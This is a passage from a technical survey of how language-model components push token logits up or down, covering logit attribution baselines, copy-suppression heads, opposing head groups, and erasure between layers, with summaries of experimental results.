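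*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces a target token's logit backward through the model, including indirect routes, to score every head and neuron. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by restoring the top-ranked components to an ablated model and measuring the right answer's probability. On the Mary and John task, the probability rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as they restored components that opposed the answer. They attribute the loss in their score partly to approximation error and partly to the target, since the answer's logit doesn't reflect how a component helps the answer by lowering its competitors' logits. They conclude that explaining only the logit misses suppressive mechanisms, such as GPT-2's negative name mover heads.

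The negative name movers lower the logit of "Mary" itself, so a signed attribution to that logit includes them as negative terms, though a list of only the most positive terms would leave them out. Attribution to a single logit misses heads that lower only a rival token's logit.

In factual recall, by contrast, a logit difference would hide components that matter. Chughtai and colleagues found that on a prompt about an athlete's sport, the MLP layers raise the logits of many sports without favouring the right one. Their contribution to the difference between the right sport and another would be about zero or even negative. But when the researchers cut the MLP layers' direct path to the logits, the loss on these prompts (the negative log-probability of the right answer) rose by 483%, compared with 17% when they cut the subject heads' direct path. The MLP layers are therefore a large part of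 why the model names a sport at all, which a comparison of two sports can't show. On prompts about countries, cutting the subject heads' path had the larger effect, raising the loss by 250%, compared with 207% for the MLP layers.

The size of a contribution also depends on which wrong answers are used as the baseline. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters in words, subtracts the average logit of the two most probable wrong answers. A component that lowers only one of these logits by 2 therefore contributes +1. It would contribute +2 if that answer alone were the baseline, and 0 if the other were.

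Using a raw logit, with no rival or average subtracted, can spoil an attribution. Chen and colleagues applied AttnLRP, an existing method whose scores for the input tokens add up to the target, to GPT-2's raw logits, which are around −100. The scores summed to a negative number on 99.5% of examples, and the method's ranking of tokens passed a deletion test on only 6% of sentences, compared with 99% when the target was the mean-centred logit. Most of what the method had divided among the tokens was an offset that doesn't affect the softmax output. Ablations have the same problem. When Oskin removed a model's top components, the target's logit and its lead over the nearest rival moved in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases on some of the models that others had trained.

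Targets that rank output tokens identically can give different attributions. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) scored prompt tokens by their influence on the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output token, using 120 questions and a model with 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability (1 would mean identical rankings). The 0.47 depends on the attribution method, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input grows from zero to its actual value. At a single point, the gradient of the probability is $p_t$ times the gradient of the log-probability, so the two targets rank components identically. Their rankings differ in Nguyen's experiment because $p_t$ changes as the input grows.

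Some neurons contribute almost nothing to any of these targets but still affect the probabilities. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined neurons in GPT-2 that write large vectors in directions the unembedding maps to almost zero. Their direct contributions are close to zero for every token, but their outputs lengthen the residual vector and so raise $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ rises by 10%, a logit difference of 3.56 shrinks to 3.24, and the odds fall from 35 to 1 to about 25 to 1. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) recounts that researchers named them entropy neurons because they change how spread out the prediction is while barely changing the order of the tokens. The first-order formula above also misses this effect because it holds $\sigma$ fixed.

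### Measuring from zero or from the average

Direct logit attribution compares a component's output with a vector of zeros. One can subtract any other baseline output $m_c$ instead:

$$\kappa_c^{(m)} = \frac{(o_c - m_c) \cdot d}{\sigma}$$

Here $d$ is the target's output direction, including the gain. The obvious alternative to a baseline of zero is the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. For example, suppose one prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, another asks the same about the Eiffel Tower, and the target is the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "France". In this example, three invented components contribute to the target, the scale is the same on both prompts, and each component's output is averaged over these two prompts.

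| Component | Colosseum, from zero | Eiffel Tower, from zero | Colosseum, from the mean | Eiffel Tower, from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| K | +4.0 | −4.0 | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| L | +0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +6.0 | −1.0 | +3.5 | −3.5 |

Component J writes the same vector on every prompt. It pushes towards "Italy", and without it the Colosseum's total would be 4.5. But it contributes nothing to the gap of 7 between the two prompts, which is usually what one wants to understand. Component L's contribution changes sign on the Colosseum prompt because it pushes towards "Italy" there, but less than it does on average. Changing the baseline also creates some cancellation on the Colosseum prompt, where there was none, and lowers the ratio on the Eiffel Tower prompt from 0.86 to 0.22.

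The averages are still part of the logit. Here they add up to 2.5, the average logit difference over the two prompts, and the contributions measured from the mean add up to the actual logit difference minus 2.5.

Heads in the first layer of GPT-2 behave a little like component J. Chen and colleagues traced which earlier heads feed the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They compared the Mary and John prompts with controls in which no name repeats. A head that detects repeats supplied 4.4% of the credit on the task prompts and 0.2% on the controls, while a first-layer head supplied 13.9% and 14.4%. By size alone, the first-layer head looks three times as important as the detector, but its share is about the same without the task. Chen and colleagues liken such heads to a bias term. But steady credit doesn't prove that a head writes a constant vector, and two of the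 first-layer heads with high credit on both sets of prompts are known detectors of repeated names.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a similar split by modelling the average behaviour of attention. Of the six GPT-2 heads that stay closest to their average behaviour, four are also among the eight that matter most for predicting the model's average representations. All four are in the first layer. They would rank high when measured from zero but low when measured from the average.

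But the average depends on the reference prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the same work found that heads which carry information about the current task are among the most predictable on generic text, so someone who looked only at such text could easily dismiss them as constant. The reverse can happen with a narrow reference set. If a head raises all names on every Mary and John prompt and does nothing elsewhere, its contribution to the logit of "Mary" disappears when we subtract its average over Mary and John prompts, but barely changes when we subtract its average over ordinary text.

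Studies often report numbers from both baselines. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* reports direct contributions, which are measured from zero, together with mean ablations. A layer that always wrote the same vector could have a large direct contribution but show no effect under mean ablation, and the two results would be consistent.

The baseline seems to make little difference for the components at the top of Oskin's list. Oskin tried zero, mean and resample ablation on them, and the share of predictions that changed differed by no more than seven percentage points between methods. If those components had written nearly the same vector on every prompt, replacing their output with the average would have left most predictions unchanged.

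## Whether opposing contributions are a mechanism or background

Random signs would produce about as much cancellation as Oskin measured, so the amount of cancellation doesn't show whether the negative terms are a mechanism or background. They may come from components that lower the logits of particular tokens in particular circumstances, in which case the opposition is a mechanism and the model would behave differently without it. Or they may be background, because thousands of components write to the same residual stream and every write has some projection onto every token's output direction. Many of those projections are negative regardless of what the components do.

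Experiments support both views. Three properties help distinguish a mechanism from background. First, a mechanism lowers some tokens much more than others. Second, an identifiable condition in the text or in earlier layers triggers the lowering. Third, removing the mechanism's components together changes the output more than removing an equal number of random components from the same layers, when tested on prompts that weren't used to choose the components. A large direct contribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for a component to have these properties.

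### Heads that lower a token they attend to

The best-known opposing components are heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7 and layer 11, head 10, counting from zero). Wang and colleagues found them in their 2022 study of the Mary and John task and named them negative name movers. Like the name movers, they attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary", the right answer, but their output lowers the logit of the name they attend to. The name movers outweigh them on nearly every prompt.

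Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads reduce the loss by limiting the model's confidence. The training loss is a negative log-probability, so it grows steeply for confident mistakes. Suppose only two names are possible. Raising the favoured name from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by 0.1 when that name is right and raises it by 2.3 when it is wrong. If the favoured name is wrong more than about 4% of the time, a head that lowers its logit enough to keep it at 90% reduces the average loss.

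McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general behaviour, of which the Mary and John result is one case. It has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
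3. The head writes against the token's output direction. This lowers its logit and leaves more probability for other continuations, such as "war".

In the Mary and John task, the head lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers predict "Mary" and "Mary" appears in the text. A vote-counting explanation would record this as a vote for "John" over "Mary". But the head lowers a token because it is copied from the text and leads the prediction, whether or not it is correct.

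Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights, which don't depend on a choice of prompts. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a given token, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then gave the head a query corresponding to the prediction of a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended most to that same token in the text. The match was much weaker when the query corresponded to a token that had been read instead of predicted. This suggests that the head wasn't simply matching similar vectors, even though GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the output. Together, the results indicate that the head suppresses specific tokens and does so when they are predicted.

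To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model at that point considered most likely to come next. From each of those outputs, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. They replaced the rest with averages and compared the model's predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With $\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}$ for the average divergence after this partial ablation and $\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$ for the average divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its mean, the share explained is

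$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%$$

So restricting the head to copy suppression disturbs the predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect altogether. The 76.9% figure covers only the head's direct path to the logits, although most of the head's effect on the loss takes that path. It isn't a share of prompts or of the head's direct contribution. The account is also incomplete, because the partial ablation keeps the head's actual attention weights. McDougall and colleagues say that they can't predict precisely when the head will suppress a token or by how much.

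The evidence supports the hedging guess reasonably well. Removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, and no other head affects this measure as much. McDougall and colleagues warn that this may be a side effect. The head may instead have formed because earlier layers copy too readily. Most words are more likely to appear again once they have appeared, so copying them is a reasonable first prediction that a later component has to correct.

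Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, provide some evidence on the order in which opposing contributions develop. They followed the Mary and John task through the training of Pythia models, whose intermediate checkpoints are public. For a period early in training, the models give the repeated name, "John", a higher logit than "Mary". At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model picks the right name on only 32% of prompts. At this stage, a set of copying heads already raises the logit of "John", but the head that will later suppress the name has barely started to do so.

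| Pythia-160M | Attention to the second "John" | Head's output along the direction of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy (step 2,000) | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 steps later | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

At the end of training, replacing this head's output with an average lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 2.66, out of 3.79. Dahiya and Blondin also copied only this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, and accuracy rose to 69%. In the two larger models they tested, the same transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap to the fully trained model.

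If suppressing heads form to correct naive copying, we would expect copying to appear first in training, as it did. But Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to know why training follows this order, and their experiments don't show whether the suppressing head responds to an earlier prediction of "John" or to the repetition itself. The head also differs from the negative name movers because it lowers the logit of "John", the wrong name, and so increases the logit difference.

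### Opposition spread over many heads

A single head can be analysed this way because it has such a large effect on its own. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found opposition in which no single head stands out. They studied prompts that give twelve short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The model has to label a thirteenth. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (a margin of 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1). In Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, the average margin is 0.68 nats.

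Gao and Gao call one group of heads readers, which attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of sentences in the same class as the new sentence and copy those labels. Another group, the brakes, contributes negatively to the logit of the most recent label. Gao and Gao ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone. They then removed the top-ranked heads together on newly sampled prompts, replacing their outputs with averages.

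| Heads removed together | Model | Change in margin (nats) | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | Qwen3-4B | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes | Qwen3-4B | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 20 readers | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.90 | +0.12 |

In Qwen3-4B, removing the readers eliminates the average margin and removing the brakes roughly triples it, but no single head changes the margin by more than 0.14 nats. In Llama-3.2-3B, 271 of the 288 heads tested change it by 0.03 nats or less, so someone who examined the heads one at a time might conclude that they have no meaningful effect.

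The random sets are a needed control because removing any 24 heads might loosen the model's predictions. The fresh prompts are needed because the top of a ranking always includes some heads that got there by luck. With both controls, the result is strong evidence that the opposition is real and repeatable. It is weaker evidence that the 24 brakes share a function. Gao and Gao chose them because removing each one raised the margin, and removing unrelated heads with that property together could also raise it.

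The argument for a shared function is based on the order of the examples. The readers attend more to recent labels. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first label and the last, which gives the last label about 1.6 to 2.3 times the attention of an equally relevant first one. Without the brakes, the model favours whichever label came last. The brakes remove this bias on average, since reordering the twelve examples leaves the average margin unchanged when they are present. They don't remove it from individual prompts. On half of the prompts, reordering still moves the margin by more than a nat, which is enough to reverse an answer when the average margin is 0.68.

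The brakes must do more than correct for recency. If removing them only strengthened the most recent label, the margin would rise on prompts where that label is right and fall where it is wrong. These cases are about equally common, so the changes would roughly cancel, but removing the brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats. Gao and Gao also describe the brakes more broadly, as heads that oppose a label that is being copied. This description fits the rise better, since the copied label is usually right, and it makes the brakes resemble copy suppression.

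One prediction based on recency failed. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a recency bias reduces accuracy more on those prompts. After 400 training steps, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 in a model fine-tuned on prompts with few examples. The brakes offset the recency bias, but we don't know whether that is why they formed.

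In another set of experiments, Gao and Gao used labels with meanings of their own. They labelled sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food", then swapped the labels. The examples favour the right label in both versions, but the meanings of the words favour it only in the first. Half the sum of the two margins therefore measures the pull of the examples, and half their difference measures the pull of word meaning. In four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, some heads reduce the pull of word meaning. The effects of removing these heads one at a time add up to 1.7 nats in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. Over the same range, the margin on swapped labels rises from −0.03 to +1.05. Four models from one family can't show that the stronger opposition causes the higher margin. But if the opposition were only background, we wouldn't expect it to grow along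 with a model's ability to follow examples that contradict what words mean.

Direct logit attribution gives different results for the same circuit. Gao and Gao split the 0.68-nat margin in Qwen3-4B into direct contributions, which added up to the model's margin with an average error of 0.045 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed +0.66 and attention in the nine layers before that +0.14, while the late MLPs contributed −0.11. Most of the readers are in the band that contributes only +0.14, although removing 20 of them lowers the margin by 0.74 nats. They work mainly by supplying label information that later heads and MLPs turn into logits. The brakes, in layers 22 to 34, aren't visible in these figures because their negative terms are already subtracted from the positive totals of both attention bands. Someone who saw only the totals by band would notice the small opposition from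 the MLPs but miss the brakes, whose removal triples the margin.

The direct contributions also help explain why so many heads are involved. No head in Qwen3-4B writes more than 0.2 nats of the margin directly, so a margin of 0.68 nats needs at least four heads writing in its favour, and more once opposing heads subtract from it. (Gao and Gao's figure of at least seven is for a margin of 1.3 nats, the amount the margin changes when the new sentence changes class.) Limited output is only part of the explanation. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers and amplified the remaining three fourfold, the margin stayed well below its original value, so the other readers evidently carry information that those three lack.

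*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) also divides heads into supporters and opponents, but the status of the opponents is less certain here. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the Mary and John study.) A function vector is a sum of the average outputs of a few heads. Adding it to the residual stream on another prompt can make the model perform the task those heads were working on. Wang studied candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts show four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as A if the digits add up to more than 7, and ask for the label of a fifth pair.

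Wang used direct logit attribution to shortlist the heads whose contributions depended on the examples' labels and those with the largest contributions. For each head, Wang compared prompts that ended in the same query but demonstrated different rules, and measured how far the head's direct path alone moved the model's preference towards the label that the rule required. Wang classed heads as writers if they moved it towards that label by at least 5% of the full difference between the prompts, and as cancellers if they moved it away by at least 5%. Wang then fixed the groups and ablated them on 500 new prompts for each of the six combinations of three models and two families of rules.

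Zeroing the cancellers raised the log-probability difference between the right and wrong labels in every setting, by 0.13 to 0.29 nats, and raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Zeroing the writers lowered the difference by 0.25 to 0.99 nats. Hidden opposition is clearest in Pythia-410M on rules that compare digits with a threshold or with each other.

| Heads removed | Replaced with zero (nats) | Replaced with their mean (nats) |
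|---|---|---|
| 8 writers | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Both groups | 0.00 | −0.17 |

With zero ablation, one could remove all fourteen heads, see no average change, and wrongly conclude that they do nothing. With mean ablation, removing both groups visibly hurts performance. The two groups have opposite signs with either baseline, but how closely they balance depends on which one is used.

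The cancellers' output depends on what is in the prompt. In each setting, Wang took the canceller with the most negative average contribution and shuffled the content it read among the positions it attended to. This removed 52% to 83% of its negative contribution, which is hard to explain if the head always wrote the same output and that output happened to point away from the right label. But the main results don't include random heads as a control, and it isn't clear what triggers the suppression.

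There are also reasons to doubt that opposing the right answer is the cancellers' function. The models are only 55% to 61% accurate on the task, where guessing would give 50%. One group of cancellers also helps on prompts that ask for antonyms, where zeroing it lowered the logit of the right answer by 1.56. Wang therefore treats "writer" and "canceller" as roles in a particular task, not as permanent types of head. The cancellers may be doing a real computation that is useful on other text but gives an unhelpful result on these rules. That would make them neither random background nor a mechanism for restraining the model.

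### Opposition between attention and feed-forward blocks

Negative instructions seem a natural place to look for suppression because they tell the model not to produce a particular word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word, for example by asking for the capital of France and forbidding "Paris". On prompts where the model would have given the forbidden word at least 80% of the time without the instruction, it still gave it in 44% of samples.

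On these high-pressure prompts, the attention block and the feed-forward block of the last layer have opposite effects on the forbidden word's logit.

| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeys | −1.2 | +9.7 | +8.5 |
| Model fails | −0.8 | +12.4 | +11.6 |

The numbers only partly support the reading that, in this layer, attention enforces the instruction while the feed-forward block resists it. Attention pushes against the word a little harder when the model obeys, but this accounts for only 0.4 of the 3.1-logit gap between the two outcomes. The rest comes from a weaker feed-forward push towards the word. The size of the feed-forward terms is also hard to interpret because Rana didn't centre the logits, so part of a term like +9.7 may be a shift shared by every token.

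An intervention supports the same conclusion. Rana took runs in which the model obeyed and replaced parts of their activations with values from runs without the instruction. Replacing the whole residual vector after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average, which must equal the instruction's full effect on those prompts because the final residual vector determines the output. Replacing the attention output of any one layer changed the probability by at most 0.10. Several layers may still suppress the word together, but Rana's results don't identify which heads would do it or compare them with random ones. The opposed terms differ with and without the instruction, so they aren't pure background, but they are much weaker evidence of a suppression mechanism than the results for head 10.7 or the brakes.

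### Negative contributions that fall on every token

These studies all began with components that seemed to oppose something. Oskin instead began with all the negative mass and asked whether a token that narrowly loses receives more of it than other tokens do.

The test uses pairs of positions in ordinary text that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. The model predicts X at the first position and Y at the second. If models reject candidates by suppressing them, X should receive unusually strong opposition at the second position, where it loses to Y. Oskin collected a hundred pairs for each of six models and compared X at the second position with a competitor drawn at random from the model's fifty most likely tokens there, and with a random token from the vocabulary. The table gives the negative mass divided by the positive mass for four of the models.

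| Model | Losing token X | Competitor | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's GPT-2-style model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 (1B) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The losing token gets no more opposition, relative to its support, than a competitor that the model didn't choose at either position. The losing token's net contribution stays positive on at least 95% of pairs, and it loses because the winner's is larger, typically by three to five logits.

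Oskin also checked whether a few strong suppressors supply an unusual share of the negative mass. Oskin counted how many components make up 90% of the negative mass, then repeated the count after shuffling the signs of the contributions to X while keeping their sizes. If a small group of suppressors dominated, the real count would be lower than the shuffled one. In Oskin's own model both counts came to 26% of all components, and in the other models they differed by at most one percentage point.

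Much of the negative mass doesn't depend on the text. Oskin split each component's activation into its average over positions and its deviation from that average. The constant part supplied about three quarters of the mass on both sides in Oskin's own model, half in GPT-2, and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. A component that lowers the logit of "Mary" by the same amount at every position isn't responding to the text. Removing the constant part left the comparison between tokens essentially unchanged, so the part that varies with the text didn't specifically oppose the losing token either.

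In the last piece of evidence, an ablation, removing the eight components that pushed hardest for the winner changed the prediction on 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing the eight that pushed hardest against the loser made the loser the prediction on only 8% to 26%. These percentages overstate the contrast, because any new prediction counts as a success in the first case, but only the loser counts in the second. Comparing tokens is more informative. Removing a competitor's eight strongest suppressors raised its logit by about as much as the same ablation raised the loser's (1.8 and 1.6 in GPT-2).

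Oskin concludes that the models contain no circuits for rejecting a particular token, and that the negative side of the sum mirrors the positive side, with thousands of components contributing to it for every token. This is a convincing description of most of the negative mass. It agrees with the random-sign calculation and adds a comparison between tokens in the same context, which the calculation couldn't provide.

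### Whether the findings conflict

Oskin's conclusion contradicts the work on suppressing heads if it is meant to cover every component. One of the six models Oskin tested is GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the same model in which McDougall and colleagues explained most of what head 10.7 does. Oskin's test didn't pick out that head, even though it was present. Comparing what the studies measured helps explain why.

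| | Copy suppression | Brakes | Opposing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | McDougall and colleagues | Gao and Gao | Oskin |
| Unit | One attention head | Whole attention heads | Neurons and single attention channels |
| Text | Web text | Twelve labelled examples and a query | Paired positions in ordinary text |
| Target | The whole output distribution | Right label minus wrong label | The losing token's logit |
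| Removed at once | One head | 24 heads | Eight neurons or channels |
| Comparison | Removing the head's whole direct effect | Random heads from the same layers | Other tokens at the same position |

The most obvious difference is the unit removed. Removing eight components disables at most eight of the 64 channels in a GPT-2 head. If a head's suppression is spread over many channels, each may be too weak to rank among the eight strongest opponents. Gao and Gao's experiment removes 24 whole heads. No single brake changes the margin by more than 0.13 nats, so removing eight channels would probably have failed to detect the brakes too.

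The count based on shuffled signs isn't sensitive enough to show whether opposing contributions are a mechanism or background. Suppose a token's logit has a net of $N$ and a negative mass of $20N$. A head that contributes $-0.5N$ is half the size of the net but supplies only 2.5% of the negative mass. By a rough calculation, concentrating that much in 64 channels would change the count by less than one percentage point, about the size of the differences that Oskin treats as agreement.

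Copy suppression also depends on the text, because it requires a predicted token that has already appeared. Oskin chose pairs by their last four tokens and their confident predictions, so the losing token needn't have appeared earlier in the text. If it did, the competitor may have appeared too, since a model's fifty most likely tokens often include words from the passage. A head that suppresses every copied candidate would then lower both tokens, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the suppression.

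Oskin also asked a different question, whether models choose between two candidates by selectively suppressing the loser. Head 10.7 and the brakes instead restrain the leading candidate. The head lowers the logit of a copied token that is ahead, and the brakes oppose a label that is being copied, which is usually the right one. One would look for them in the negative contributions to the winner, whereas Oskin's test examined those to the loser.

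The two sets of findings are therefore compatible if each is read more narrowly. Most of the negative mass on a token is unselective, and a small part of it comes from heads that respond to something specific. No study has measured how small that part is. The evidence for selective heads varies a lot in quality. Head 10.7 has a known trigger and an effect that its weights predict, and ablating the brakes together has a far larger effect than the random control. The cancellers depend on the content of the prompt but have no known trigger or random control. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

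One could test this more directly by running Oskin's comparison on GPT-2, with channels grouped into heads and positions sorted by whether the leading candidate has already appeared in the text. If copy suppression makes up a noticeable part of the opposing mass, the negative contributions to that candidate should be larger where it has appeared, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 should supply most of the difference. If the difference is too small to see among tens of thousands of other terms, copy suppression would still be a mechanism, but adding up negative contributions would be a poor way to find it.

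## When a later component removes what an earlier one wrote

A component can also lower a logit by removing something an earlier component wrote. Suppose an early head writes a vector that other layers need, and this vector happens to point partly along the output direction of "bottom". A later head reads the vector and writes its negative. Direct logit attribution then shows one head raising the logit of "bottom" and another lowering it, although neither head was responding to anything that makes "bottom" a likely next word.

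In erasure, a later component removes what an earlier one wrote. The negative term exists only because the positive one does, and neither reflects evidence about the answer. Suppression heads such as GPT-2's head 10.7 also respond to what earlier components wrote, but they respond to a prediction of a particular token.

### What attribution assigns to the writer and the eraser

The writer adds a vector $w$ to the residual stream. The eraser reads $w$ and adds $-cw$, where $c$ is the fraction it removes. The writer's direct contribution is $d$. The last column of the table uses $c = 0.9$ and $d = 5$.

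| | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's direct contribution | $d$ | +5.0 |
| Eraser's direct contribution | $-cd$ | −4.5 |
| Sum | $(1-c)d$ | +0.5 |

If we remove the writer and rerun the model, the eraser has nothing to erase, so both terms disappear and the logit falls by only 0.5 (assuming that $\sigma$ stays fixed and no other component reads $w$). The writer's direct contribution therefore overstates its total effect along this path by a factor of $1/(1-c)$, which is 10 here and would be 100 if the eraser removed 99%. The eraser's contribution does match its total effect, since removing the eraser alone raises the logit by 4.5. Together the two heads have a gross contribution of 9.5 and a cancellation ratio of 0.95, and both would rank high in a list ordered by size of contribution.

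A real eraser usually does other things too, so its output is $-cw$ plus something unrelated. To isolate the part that depends on the writer, one can compute the eraser's output $E$ twice, with and without $w$ in its input $r$, and subtract:

$$E(r) - E(r - w) = -cw$$

This test also rules out a coincidence. A head might always write the same vector, which happens to point against $w$. Its negative contribution would then remain after we removed the writer, and the subtraction would give zero.

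### The first demonstration, in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, gave the first concrete demonstration of erasure misleading direct logit attribution. (The paper appeared at a workshop in 2024.) They studied GELU-4L, a small model with four layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. To measure how much of a vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$, they defined the projection ratio:

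$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if $a$ contains all of $b$, 0 if the two are perpendicular, and negative if $a$ points against $b$.

They looked for writers by taking each component's output as $b$ and the residual stream at later points as $a$, over 300 samples of text. Head 0.2 stood out because its ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. To find the erasers, they took the outputs of later components as $a$. Six of the eight heads in the third layer consistently produced outputs that opposed head 0.2's, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. In the middle half of cases, the share removed ranged from 70% to 113%, so these heads sometimes removed more than head 0.2 had written.

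The researchers then subtracted head 0.2's output from the content that the third-layer heads read, without changing their attention weights. This raised the ratio after that attention block from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the heads reading what head 0.2 wrote.

To measure the effect on attribution, they took the two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 texts and computed contributions to the logit difference between them. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part isolated by subtraction. This part's contribution correlated with head 0.2's at −0.702, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so the erasing heads removed on average about 0.61 of every unit that head 0.2 appeared to add to a logit difference. By the algebra above, head 0.2's direct contribution overstates what remains by a factor of about 2.6. The 90.7%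 figure would give a factor of 10, but it counts everything the six heads write along head 0.2's output, including what they would write anyway.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote prompts on which attribution misleads. They picked four tokens whose output directions align with head 0.2's output, including "bottom" and "Church", and for each one wrote a prompt that the model completes with that token. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and head 0.2 makes a sizeable direct contribution to that difference. But head 0.2's contribution hardly changed when they replaced its input with the input from each of 300 unrelated texts. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of the four other heads that ranked highest on each prompt.

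These prompts are good evidence that head 0.2 isn't responding to the cupboard. They are weaker evidence of erasure, because a head that wrote a constant vector that no later component erased would pass the same test, and it would actually raise the logit of "bottom" on every prompt. The main evidence for erasure is the subtraction experiments. The prompts also can't show how often attribution misleads, since the researchers chose the tokens to produce the effect. The study covers only one writing head in one small model, and it doesn't identify what the layers between writing and erasure use the head's output for.

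### Erasure in larger models

Similar reversals occur between whole layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors from adjacent layers pointed partly against each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Those from layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average. When the researchers doubled a layer's output in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the opposition is at least partly a reaction to that output, as erasure requires.

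They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones, though they say they didn't test this. If that were right, the negative terms would be evidence about the answer after all. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, give good reason to doubt it. They applied the subtraction test to the feed-forward blocks of ten models, removing the previous layer's output from a block's input and measuring how the block's output changed along that direction. In all ten, the presence of the previous layer's output caused the block to write against it. But the effect was even stronger when they used the same layer's output from a different token, which there was no reason to remove at that position.

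The cause appears to be the activation function. All ten models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the residual stream, pass one of them (the gate) through a function that is slightly negative for negative inputs, and multiply the result by the other. A neuron with a closed gate therefore writes a small negative amount instead of zero. Most neurons in the middle layers write roughly along a direction they read, so the closed ones subtract a little of that direction. Together, they subtract 15% to 46% of an average direction's size.

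In the algebra above, $c$ is typically between 0.15 and 0.46 after a single feed-forward block. Scaling all contributions down by the same factor wouldn't correct for this, because the effect varies widely between directions and the block amplifies a fifth to a third of them. A component's direct contribution will often differ from what remains of its output at the last layer, even if no head specializes in erasing it. Unselective damping would also fit Oskin's finding that the negative mass falls on every token, although random signs could explain that too.

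The reversals may matter most for early components. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B and the residual stream it was added to. In much of the first half of the network, the output pointed against the stream, while in the second half it mostly reinforced it. The measure is coarse, because a layer that erases one feature and strengthens another can have a cosine near zero.

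### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

In the example with $c = 0.9$, the writer has a direct effect of +5 on the logit and an indirect effect of −4.5 through the eraser. The total effect of +0.5 is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between two large numbers.

Measuring total effects exactly is expensive, because each component needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching is a common shortcut. Let $n$ be a component's activation on the prompt and $n'$ its activation on a contrasting prompt. The method multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the output measure $\mathcal{L}$:

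$$\hat{I} = (n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

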